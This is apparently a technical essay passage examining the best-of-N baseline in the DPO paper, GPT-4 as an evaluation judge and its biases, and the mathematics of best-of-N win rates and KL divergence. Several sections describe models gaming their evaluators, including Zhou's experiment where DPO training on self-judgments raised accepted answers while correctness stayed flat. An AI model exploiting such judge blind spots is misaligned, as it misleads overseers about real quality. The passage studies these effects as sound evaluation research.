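The choice of N = 128 for dialogue is based on a short appendix about the baseline. Rafailov and colleagues ran best-of-N on both the Reddit posts and the dialogue questions, with N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128. At N = 1 there is only one sample to choose from, so the first point on each curve shows the SFT or Preferred-FT model by itself. They report that performance "plateaus after roughly 64-128 samples", and in the main text they put the plateau for dialogue at 128.

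However, 128 is the largest N in the experiment, and showing that the curve has levelled off there would require results at larger values. At most, the experiment shows that the curve was nearly flat between 64 and 128, a single step on each task.

That last step is also shorter than the others. Every earlier step multiplies N by four, while the step from 64 to 128 only doubles it. Suppose that each doubling of N added exactly 3 percentage points to the win rate, with no levelling off at all:

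| Step | Doublings | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 6 points |
| 4 to 16 | 2 | 6 points |
| 16 to 64 | 2 | 6 points |
| 64 to 128 | 1 | 3 points |

The final gain would be half the size of the one before. Only a final gain clearly smaller than half would show real flattening, though a reader who looked only at the successive win rates might mistake the halving for the start of a plateau.

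Noise makes that hard to establish. If win rates are near 50% and each N is tested on separate prompts, getting the 95% margin of error on a difference down to 3 percentage points takes about 2,100 prompts at each N. The appendix doesn't give the number of prompts used. With a few hundred, a true gain of 3 points could easily look like no gain or a small loss. Using the same prompts at every N would help, as would averaging over subsets of a pool of many more than 128 samples per prompt.

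The appendix also omits the sampling temperature, which affects how much drawing more samples can help. The reported range could therefore shift with different models, scorers or settings.

Larger values of N were feasible in research, since Stiennon and colleagues had already gone up to 2,048 candidates per post and Gao and colleagues to 60,000. Adding N = 256 and N = 512 to the DPO experiment would have shown whether the curves stayed flat, began to fall or kept rising slowly.

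Whether the curve was still rising at N = 128 matters most for dialogue. If it was, a larger N might have overtaken DPO there, and the result "as well or better" would hold only up to the N that the researchers chose. Rafailov and colleagues consider best-of-N impractical even at moderate N, so this would hardly make it attractive in a product, but it would change what we can conclude from the experiment about how much quality the scorer could extract from the candidates.

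### Who was compared with whom

These experiments compared DPO and best-of-N indirectly. GPT-4 compared each with a fixed answer, and the researchers then compared the two win rates. This method needs only one set of judgments per system to place it on a common scale, but it discards information. If DPO's summary and the best-of-N summary both beat the human-written one, each counts as one win, even when one is much better than the other.

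Two systems could win on the same 60% of prompts and lose on the rest. Their win rates would be equal, yet in a direct comparison one could beat the other on anywhere from 0% to 100% of prompts. Real results are unlikely to be so lopsided, but a small difference between two indirect win rates is weak evidence of which output a reader would prefer.

The appendix by Rafailov and colleagues contains three sample judgments on summaries, all comparing DPO with PPO, and four on dialogue, all comparing DPO with the dataset's preferred reply. None includes a best-of-N output, so readers can't see what the baseline's winning responses looked like or how they differed from DPO's.

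The table below lists the comparisons in the paper. The appendix doesn't name the opponent or the judge for the test of different values of N, so the table lists those from the main experiments, on the assumption that they were the same.

| Experiment | Systems tested | Opponent | Judge | Best-of-N included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DPO, PPO (learned and true reward), Preferred-FT, simpler loss | None; average reward and KL divergence | Sentiment classifier | No |
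| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, SFT, Preferred-FT, PPO, DPO, best-of-N | Human-written summary | GPT-4 | Yes, N not given in the text |
| News summaries | DPO, PPO | Dataset's summary | GPT-4 | No |
| Human study on Reddit summaries | DPO, SFT, PPO at temperature 1 | PPO at temperature 0 | Human volunteers and GPT-4 | No |
| Single-turn dialogue | Pythia-2.8B, Preferred-FT, DPO, best-of-N | Dataset's preferred reply | GPT-4 | Yes, N = 128 |
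| Different values of N, both tasks | Best-of-N | Human-written summary or preferred reply (assumed) | GPT-4 (assumed) | Yes, N = 1, 4, 16, 64, 128 |
| Sample judgments, summaries | DPO | PPO | GPT-4 | No |
| Sample judgments, dialogue | DPO | Dataset's preferred reply | GPT-4 | No |

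## GPT-4 as the judge of the outputs

The DPO paper's conclusions about best-of-N depend on GPT-4's judgments. Rafailov and colleagues used the same version of the model, gpt-4-0314, throughout. They had human volunteers check its judgments on some summaries, but not on dialogue or any best-of-N outputs.

### The instructions

After its one-sentence explanation, GPT-4 had to answer "A" or "B". It could not declare a tie, so it had to pick a winner even when the two texts were equally good.

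The researchers wrote two prompts for judging summaries. With the simple prompt, S, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covers the most important points of the post. With the concise prompt, C, they asked the same question but added that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details, and that a good summary is precise and concise. They tried C because GPT-4 with S preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The win rates from C were generally closer to human ones, so they used C for the main results.

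The dialogue prompt's only criterion for comparing responses is helpfulness. It doesn't mention accuracy, length or harm, although people labelled the dataset for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It also has no concise version, so if GPT-4 had the same preference for length in dialogue, the instructions didn't correct for it.

Later papers borrowed these prompts but didn't all use the same one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, tested a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training. They used the simple wording for summaries and identified the judge only as "GPT-4". In their experiment, standard DPO fell to a win rate of 25% at temperature 1, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found it fairly insensitive to temperature. The prompt, the version of GPT-4 or the training run may each explain part of the difference, so win rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

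### The human study

Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly from computer science, who were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors. Each compared 25 pairs of Reddit summaries. One finished too late for the analysis, which left 600 judgments. The volunteers answered the question from the simple prompt, so nobody told them to favour concise summaries. The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers, which made up about 1% of the total.

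One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at 0.25, or PPO at temperature 1. The researchers chose these three to cover good, middling and poor summaries. They assigned two volunteers to each pair that included a DPO or temperature-1 PPO summary, and one to each pair that included an SFT summary.

| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
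|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments counted | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with prompt S | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with prompt C | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (S) with a human | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (C) with a human | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, human with human | 65% | not measured | 87% |

PPO came out ahead of DPO when GPT-4 judged with the simple prompt, but behind it with the concise prompt, on the same summaries. This is a problem for a comparison of training methods, since the order of the two leading methods depended on a remark about conciseness in the judge's prompt.

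The standard error of a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent judgments is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 58% and 272 judgments, that is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 64%. The judgments weren't fully independent, because two volunteers judged most pairs and tended to agree. Allowing for this raises the standard error to about 3.4 points and widens the interval to about 51% to 65%. The interval still excludes 50%, but only narrowly, so the human preference for DPO over PPO remains statistically significant.

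GPT-4's judgments don't establish a preference for either DPO or PPO. The comparison used only 150 distinct DPO-PPO pairs, which gives a standard error of about 4 points if GPT-4 judged each pair once, so win rates of 47% and 54% are both compatible with a tie. PPO at temperature 1 is clearly worse than PPO at temperature 0 by every measure in the table.

The SFT column is the most interesting one for best-of-N. The volunteers gave the SFT model a 43% win rate against PPO, with a standard error of 4.5 points, so they may have had no real preference between the two. With GPT-4 as the judge, the SFT win rate was only 32%, even with the better prompt. GPT-4 and the volunteer disagreed on 21% of these pairs. For the win rates to differ by 11 points, the volunteer must have preferred the SFT summary in about three-quarters of those disagreements.

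Best-of-N selects from summaries generated by that same SFT model. If GPT-4 undervalued the selected summaries in the same way, the DPO paper understated the baseline on this task. But selection may remove the features that GPT-4 disliked. The study included no best-of-N summaries, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 undervalued them. It also used PPO summaries as the comparison, whereas the main experiment compared each system with human-written summaries.

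Prompt C's advantage over S is clearer for averages than for individual verdicts. On the DPO pairs, the win rate based on GPT-4's verdicts was 11 points below the human figure with S and 4 points below with C, but agreement with individual volunteers fell from 70% to 67%. That drop is small enough to be noise. A judge's average can become more accurate even if it makes just as many mistakes, provided that more of them cancel out.

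### A few of GPT-4's verdicts

The appendix to the DPO paper prints sample judgments. In one, the user asks "what is 7 plus 2". The DPO model answers nine, checks its answer, and then starts to teach an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred reply is "11", which GPT-4 chose as the direct and accurate answer. Rafailov and colleagues point out the mistake in their caption. The preferred replies used for comparison can be wrong because each only had to beat one alternative.

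GPT-4 made an error in DPO's favour when it judged two replies to a request for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The DPO reply falsely called African Americans the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time, and it broke off mid-sentence at the length limit. The dataset's reply expressed doubt about writing an essay, offered to help the user think it through, and asked what the main points were. GPT-4 preferred the DPO reply for its detail and suggested topics, and didn't mention the false claim in its one-sentence explanation.

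GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary of a post about low-calorie pasta to PPO's because DPO's didn't assume that the writer needed to lose weight. But the post came from r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, so PPO's assumption was reasonable.

These examples show that GPT-4 could miss a wrong sum and reward a detailed falsehood, but not how often it did so, because the researchers chose which examples to print. They also don't show which method gained overall, since DPO lost a win because of the sum and gained one because of the essay. Answering either question would require checking a random sample of verdicts. If the error rate were around 10%, a sample of about 400 would be enough to estimate it to within 3 percentage points.

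The direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. Suppose people would prefer one system 70% of the time, and the judge gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong. The measured win rate would be 62%, which understates the lead but keeps the preferred system ahead. If the errors mostly favour one system, they can reverse the result, and testing on more prompts won't correct it.

### Position bias

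Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a text for its place in the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents this bias from systematically favouring either method but can still leave the measured win rate closer to 50%. If position alone decides 30% of the comparisons, those split evenly between the methods, and a true 65% win rate on the rest becomes 60.5% overall. Another remedy, which takes twice as many judge calls, is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie when the verdicts differ.

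Newer judges still have this problem, but its size depends greatly on how researchers measure it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They showed every pair of answers in both orders and defined position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 8.3.

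A judge with almost no average bias towards either position can still change its verdicts often when the answers swap places, if it favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, measures how often a verdict changes when the two versions are swapped. For Claude Opus 4.6 this happened in about 30% of cases with labelled advertisements and 32% with unlabelled ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 27% and 28%. These numbers don't contradict the MT-Bench result, because the material was different and the judges could call ties.

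This problem has not obviously gone away in later models. In *mimeo* (2026), an exploratory test of AI agents given written expert knowledge, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict on 54% to 88% of pairs when the order of the outputs was swapped, depending on the experiment and the question. A GPT-5.6 model did so on 54% to 79%.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on pairs of texts that people had already ranked. It found position bias mostly on pairs ranked close together, perhaps because a judge is more likely to choose by order when the texts differ little in quality. DPO and PPO summaries are probably close too, since the volunteers agreed with each other on only 65% of those pairs.

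The direction of position bias also varies. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes models as overwhelmingly preferring the first option, but in a test on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in 87% of the verdicts that depended on order, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 83%. A fixed correction based on one judge could therefore make another judge's verdicts worse.

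Some tests look for position bias by giving the judge two identical answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models this way and found a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But this test may miss bias that appears only when the answers differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges called every identical pair a tie in both orders, but order affected their verdicts when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't.

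A judge's repeatability also doesn't show that it is unbiased, since a model that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest position biases of the 21 models, although both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs.

### Length and formatting

Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't reduce length bias, because it doesn't change how long they are. Rafailov and colleagues noticed this bias in GPT-4, and recent studies disagree about how much of it remains.

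Soumik expanded each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length in a way that should lead an unbiased judge to call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. Five judges appear in both studies.

| Judge | Preference for expanded answers | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
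|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small, but three of the same models clearly favoured padding on Soumik's test. The designs probably explain much of the difference. Ordinary answers differ in accuracy, coverage and tone as well as length, and those differences can hide a preference for length that shows up once the content is held fixed. Norman and colleagues' correlation may be the better guide to how much length affects the benchmark they used. Soumik's controlled test is more relevant when comparing two methods of similar quality, one of which writes longer answers, though its sample of 50 pairs per judge is small.

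A judge is sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. Soumik also cut some answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, and each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Formatting had an even larger effect. When the content was the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Markdown (headings, lists and bold type) with a score of +0.76, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 and GPT-4o only +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. This probably matters little for one-paragraph Reddit summaries, but it could matter a great deal if best-of-N is compared with another method on modern chatbot answers, because the best-of-N scorer may also select for formatting.

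One way to deal with length is to estimate its effect and subtract it. Soumik credits length-controlled win rates to Dubois and colleagues (2024). In a simplified form, an analyst fits the model

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(a+b\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $b$ measures how strongly the judge responds to it, and $a$ is the advantage that remains at equal length. The corrected win rate is $\sigma(a)$. For example, suppose a system wins 60% of comparisons, and its extra length contributes 0.3 to the quantity inside $\sigma$. Its win rate at equal length would be about 53%.

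Correcting for length can change how large an improvement appears. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, standard DPO had a raw win rate of 37.4% and their version 38.2%. With length controlled, the rates were 40.4% and 43.4%, so the gap grew from 0.8 points to 2.9. Neither gap is necessarily the true one, because when an answer is longer because it covers something useful, adjusting for length removes some of its real advantage.

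Prompt C is meant to make a similar correction by instruction, but it doesn't measure how much length contributed to each verdict. A length-controlled analysis of the original experiment would have been useful, especially for dialogue, where the result was so close. Wu and colleagues repeated the dialogue experiment using standard DPO with the same dataset and model size, and obtained a GPT-4 win rate of 51.5% against the preferred replies. A bias of 2 points would be enough to move that below 50%.

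### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats it as particularly worrying because it can undermine the validity of the whole evaluation. Many researchers also worry that a judge may favour outputs from other models in its family.

A model's bias toward its own text is hard to measure, since that text may simply be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains. Having two models judge the same outputs gives some indication. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each model in turn as the judge. Switching judges moved the scores by about 4% of the full range on average, and both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent. A shift of that size would matter only between systems with similar scores.

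The DPO paper has little to fear from direct self-preference, since neither DPO's outputs nor best-of-N's came from GPT-4.

### When agreement with people is enough

Rafailov and colleagues have a reasonable answer to much of this. They found that GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as the volunteers agreed with each other, and it makes little sense to expect more agreement from a model than from a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of chat assistants, in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, comparable to agreement between people.

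A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4 with prompt C was at least as good a judge of the DPO pairs as one more volunteer. If every pair has a consensus verdict, and each volunteer independently gives it with the same probability, then 65% agreement between volunteers implies that each gave the consensus verdict about 77% of the time. To agree with individual volunteers 67% of the time, GPT-4 must have matched the consensus on about 81% of pairs.

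Raw agreement can flatter a judge, however. PPO at temperature 1 lost so consistently that a judge who always chose the other summary would have agreed with the volunteers 83% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each side. A $\kappa$ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Calculated from the percentages in the human study, $\kappa$ between volunteers is about 0.28 on the DPO pairs and 0.54 on the high-temperature PPO pairs. Between GPT-4 with prompt C and a volunteer, it is about 0.33 on the DPO pairs and 0.40 on the PPO pairs. GPT-4 therefore agreed with volunteers about as well as they agreed with each other on the DPO pairs, where the comparison was close and volunteers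 agreed only slightly more than chance. On the PPO pairs, where the comparison was easier, GPT-4 agreed with volunteers less than they agreed with each other.

Norman and colleagues center their study on this correction and report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a $\kappa$ of only about 0.48. This probably overstates the gap, since 85% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of 0.70 if the two labels were equally common. The 85% figure also leaves out pairs that people called ties, so if $\kappa$ includes them, the two numbers come from different sets of pairs. Their comparison across benchmarks is more informative. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o matched 67% of the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96%. Newer judges should therefore make fewer mistakes like the one about 7 plus 2, even if they are only slightly better at predicting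 which answers people prefer.

Human-level agreement is enough when the gap between systems is large and the judge's errors don't depend on which system wrote the text. The finding that PPO gets worse at temperature 1 comfortably meets both conditions. Human-level agreement is not enough for small gaps, because GPT-4 applies the same preferences to every prompt, while the different tastes of twenty-four volunteers partly cancel. Having GPT-4 judge a thousand prompts therefore reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove any bias.

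Agreement between GPT-4 and human judges on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. The volunteers judged summaries of posts that they could read in full. A dialogue reply may contain claims that a judge has to verify from memory, and the DPO paper reports no measure of agreement for dialogue.

### Why the scorer and the judge should be different

A judge with odd tastes is a bigger problem for best-of-N if it also acts as the scorer. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good, and one model both selects a response and judges it, with consistent but meaningless preferences. The selected response has already beaten N − 1 others by that model's standards. It will lose to a new opponent only if the opponent would have ranked first among all N + 1, which has probability 1/(N + 1). Its win rate is therefore

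$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

or 80% at N = 4 and over 98% at N = 64, with no improvement in quality. The system has simply learned what its examiner likes. A judge whose preferences were unrelated to the scorer's would give 50% at every N.

The DPO paper avoids this trap by using a reward model as the scorer and GPT-4 as the judge.

Using two models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose the responses are again equally good, and the scorer's and the judge's ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. Best of 64 would still have a win rate of about 69%. If the DPO paper's reward model favored longer responses, as GPT-4 does, part of best-of-N's measured gain may have come from length. DPO also learned from human preference pairs, so it could have benefited in the same way, and it isn't clear which method would have gained more.

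Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an extreme example of shared mistakes. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly.

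Outside judges didn't solve the problem. Training raised the share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama model from 48% to 57%, and by a Gemma model from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Zhou reports that best-of-N selection produces the same pattern in code and competition mathematics without training.

These experiments restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers to exploit. When the model could reason step by step, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller, roughly 9 to 13 points. The results are a reason to watch for shared blind spots, but they do not measure GPT-4's error in the DPO comparison.

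For problems with a definite answer, requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before assessing the candidate reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. A summary has no single correct answer, so this method doesn't transfer easily to the Reddit task.

Researchers can repeat an evaluation with judges that had no role in selection. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of systems that choose among answers from several models, did this with three new judges, and all four of its main comparisons came out in the same direction. But one of them, GPT-4o-mini, called a tie in 99.6% of cases, so the check effectively relied on the other two judges.

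*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of a field that relies heavily on automatic judges, recommends using different model families to write and judge, checking the judge against human judgments of a varied sample, and keeping at least one measure that doesn't use a judge. For best-of-N, the sample should include responses chosen at the largest N in the experiment. These responses have been through the most selection, so a mistake shared by the scorer and the judge would do the most damage there.

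## How quality rises with N when the scorer is right

Suppose the scorer always gives the higher score to the response the judge would prefer. The results of best-of-N then depend only on N, the opponent and what the reference model can write. The win rate still flattens as N grows, so the plateau that Rafailov and colleagues reported at 64 to 128 samples is not by itself evidence that errors in their reward model caused it.

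### Win rate against the same model

Let the opponent be a single unselected response from the reference model. The N candidates and the opponent all have the same chance of being the best, so, ignoring ties, the win rate is the same as for a model that judges its own selections:

$$P(\text{win})=1-\frac{1}{N+1}=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

In that case the preferences could be meaningless, whereas here the assumption is that they are the ones that matter.

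The formula does not depend on the task, the model or how much the responses differ in quality, so best of 64 should always beat its own reference model 98.5% of the time. WebGPT's best-of-64 system won 68% of the time with human judges. Some of the difference must come from the scorer's errors, and some comes from randomness in the judges' verdicts, which no scorer can predict. If a judge reversed 20% of verdicts at random, perfect selection from 64 candidates would win only about 79% of the time.

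The symmetry argument also works for two best-of-N systems that share a model and a perfect scorer. If one draws N responses and the other draws K, the first wins with probability N/(N + K), so doubling N wins two-thirds of direct comparisons at any N. For example, best of 128 beats best of 64 two-thirds of the time, although their win rates against a single sample are 99.2% and 98.5%. Those win rates are already close to 100%, so the curve looks flat while the responses are still getting better.

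### Distance from the reference model

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model has an equally simple formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below $u$ only if all N draws do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. Best-of-N therefore multiplies a response's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average log of this factor over the responses best-of-N selects. At N = 4, the best possible response becomes four times as likely, a median response half as likely, and the worst almost disappears.

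The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses that best-of-N returns:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N+(N-1)\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log u\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals $-1/N$. If every returned response were N times as likely as before, the KL divergence would be $\log N$. The subtracted term, which is always less than 1, accounts for returned responses that score below the very top.

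This derivation requires only that the scorer produces no ties, so a scorer that ranked responses by meaningless criteria would give the same KL divergence without improving quality.

The table evaluates both formulas at the values of N in the DPO paper's appendix. The last column shows the expected quality of the best of N responses, in standard deviations above the average response, assuming the quality of the model's responses is normally distributed.

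| N | Win rate against one sample | KL divergence (nats) | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 2.59 |

Quality keeps rising, but each doubling of N adds less. The first doubling adds about 0.56 standard deviations, the second 0.47, and the doubling from 64 to 128 only 0.25. Even with 60,000 draws, the most Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, expected quality would reach only about 4.3 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 10 nats.

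The slowdown depends on how common exceptionally good responses are. If quality had an exponential distribution, with its longer upper tail, each doubling of N would eventually add about 0.7 standard deviations, and the gains would never shrink. If many responses were close to a maximum, a few draws would capture nearly all the improvement. The win rate against a single sample would be the same in every case, because it depends only on how the responses rank.

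### The correction for repeated responses

Many researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, had treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that both it and N/(N + 1) are upper bounds. The derivation above assumes that no two draws are ever the same, but a language model can write the same response twice.

Their example of a model with two equally likely outputs makes the difference plain. Best-of-N returns the worse output with probability $2^{-N}$, so the true KL divergence is

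$$\mathrm{KL}=\log 2-h(2^{-N}),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

If a model has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the model never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, because neither output can become more than twice as likely as it was. The usual formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, grows without limit. At N = 4 it gives 0.64 nats, while the true value is 0.46, and at N = 128 it gives 3.86.

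The win rate, counting ties as half a win, is also lower, at 71.9% instead of 80% for N = 4. It approaches 75% as N grows, because best-of-N almost always returns the better output but the opponent also returns it half the time, which makes a tie.

How much this matters depends on the probability $p_2$ that two independent draws are identical. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)p_2$, and the win-rate formula by at most $(N-1)p_2/2$. If two draws match one time in a million, the errors at N = 128 are at most about 0.03 nats and 0.01 percentage points. Both formulas should be very accurate for a paragraph-long summary at an ordinary temperature, but they may not be for a short factual question. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the KL formula was already quite inaccurate at N of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

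In published charts of win rate against KL divergence, the error makes best-of-N look worse than it is, because the formula overstates its distance from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate based on the probability that the reference model gives to the returned response. They conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true KL divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated tests, but they have not proved it.

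### Win rate against a fixed answer

The win rates in the DPO paper follow a different curve, because the opponent is a fixed comparison answer. Suppose that answer beats a fraction $q$ of the model's own responses to the prompt. Best-of-N loses only if all N candidates lose to it, so

$$P(\text{win})=1-q^N$$

This is the calculation behind pass@k, with "beats the comparison answer" in place of "is correct". If the comparison answer is a random response from the same model, $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and averaging $1-q^N$ over that range gives the earlier result, N/(N + 1).

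A test set contains prompts with different values of $q$, and the reported win rate is an average over those prompts. For example, a test set might consist of three equally common prompts, where the comparison answer beats 50% of the model's responses to the first, 90% to the second, and 100% to the third.

| Prompt | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
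| q = 0.9 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| q = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 20% | 43% | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The average stops rising at about 64 samples even though the scorer is perfect. By then best-of-N wins on every prompt that the model can win, and more samples can't help with the last one. These values of $q$ are invented, not fitted to the DPO data, but they show that a model's limits alone can produce a plateau in the range that Rafailov and colleagues reported.

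The win rate at N = 1 is a poor guide to where such a curve will end. If all three prompts had $q=0.8$, the average would again start at 20%, but it would reach 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. The height of the plateau depends on how many prompts are out of reach, and one sample per prompt isn't enough to tell how many there are.

In practice $q$ is rarely exactly 1. At a temperature above zero, a model gives some probability to almost any text, including one better than the comparison answer. If $q=0.9999$, best of 128 wins about 1% of the time, and an even chance of winning takes roughly 6,900 draws. A curve can therefore stay flat over the range that researchers test and rise again far beyond it. Beirami and colleagues constructed a similar case for KL divergence, with 200 possible outputs. The best three had probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The KL divergence levelled off, then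 rose again at around 1,000 draws and at around 100,000, as the rarer outputs began to appear among the draws.

A researcher can test whether a plateau comes from the model or the scorer by having the judge compare every candidate with the comparison answer. If none of the 128 candidates wins, no scorer could have picked a winner for that prompt. If several win but the scorer picked one that loses, the scorer caused the loss. This would take 128 comparisons per prompt, which is affordable for a few hundred prompts with GPT-4 as the judge.

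### How many samples it takes to match a better model

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, put the model's limits in more general terms. They ask how many samples best-of-N needs to match the win rate of some better target model $\pi^*$. The answer depends on how much likelier the target model makes its responses than the reference model does. For any number $M$, they define

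$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y \max\big(\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),\,0\big)$$

which is the part of the target model's probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference model's. With a perfect scorer, their argument bounds the shortfall in win rate by $\mathcal{E}_M+e^{-N/M}$, up to a constant factor.

The argument compares best-of-N with a program that imitates the target model by choosing from the same N candidates, all sampled from the base model. The program accepts or rejects each candidate at random, and the chance of acceptance is higher for responses that the target model makes much more likely than the base model does. If the target model makes no response more than $M$ times as likely as the base model does, and N is several times $M$, the program almost always accepts a candidate, and its output is distributed almost exactly like the target model's. Best-of-N returns the best of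 the same candidates, so it can't do worse than the program.

Suppose the target model gives an excellent answer half the time, while the reference model gives one once in 1,000 attempts. Best of 128 then finds an excellent answer only 12% of the time, and matching the target model's rate takes about 690 draws. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample from the reference model and score the results needs on the order of $M$ samples, apart from logarithmic factors, even with a perfect scorer.

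The analysis also covers opponents other than the reference model, such as the GPT-4 answers used in some benchmarks. The bound then includes a penalty when the opponent's responses are much rarer under the reference model, but this penalty is multiplied by the scorer's errors, so it is zero here.

### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

Best-of-N achieves a very high win rate for its KL divergence from the reference model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares its win rate with the highest that any distribution of responses could achieve at the same KL divergence.

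They use the fact that a model's win rate against the reference model is the average of $u$ over its responses. Maximising the win rate under a KL penalty is therefore the standard preference-training objective with $u$ in place of the reward. The best distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where a larger $c$ allows a larger KL divergence. Its win rate is

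$$1-\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{e^c-1}$$

Best-of-N comes within one percentage point of this optimum at every N. The gap is largest at N = 2, where their formulas give 66.7% for best-of-N and 67.6% for the optimum. At N = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and by N = 16 they differ by about 0.01 points.

The two distributions are close because both shift probability steeply towards the top of the ranking. At N = 4, best-of-N makes the very best responses 4 times as likely, compared with 4.95 times for the optimum at the same KL divergence. For median responses, the factors are 0.50 and 0.42.

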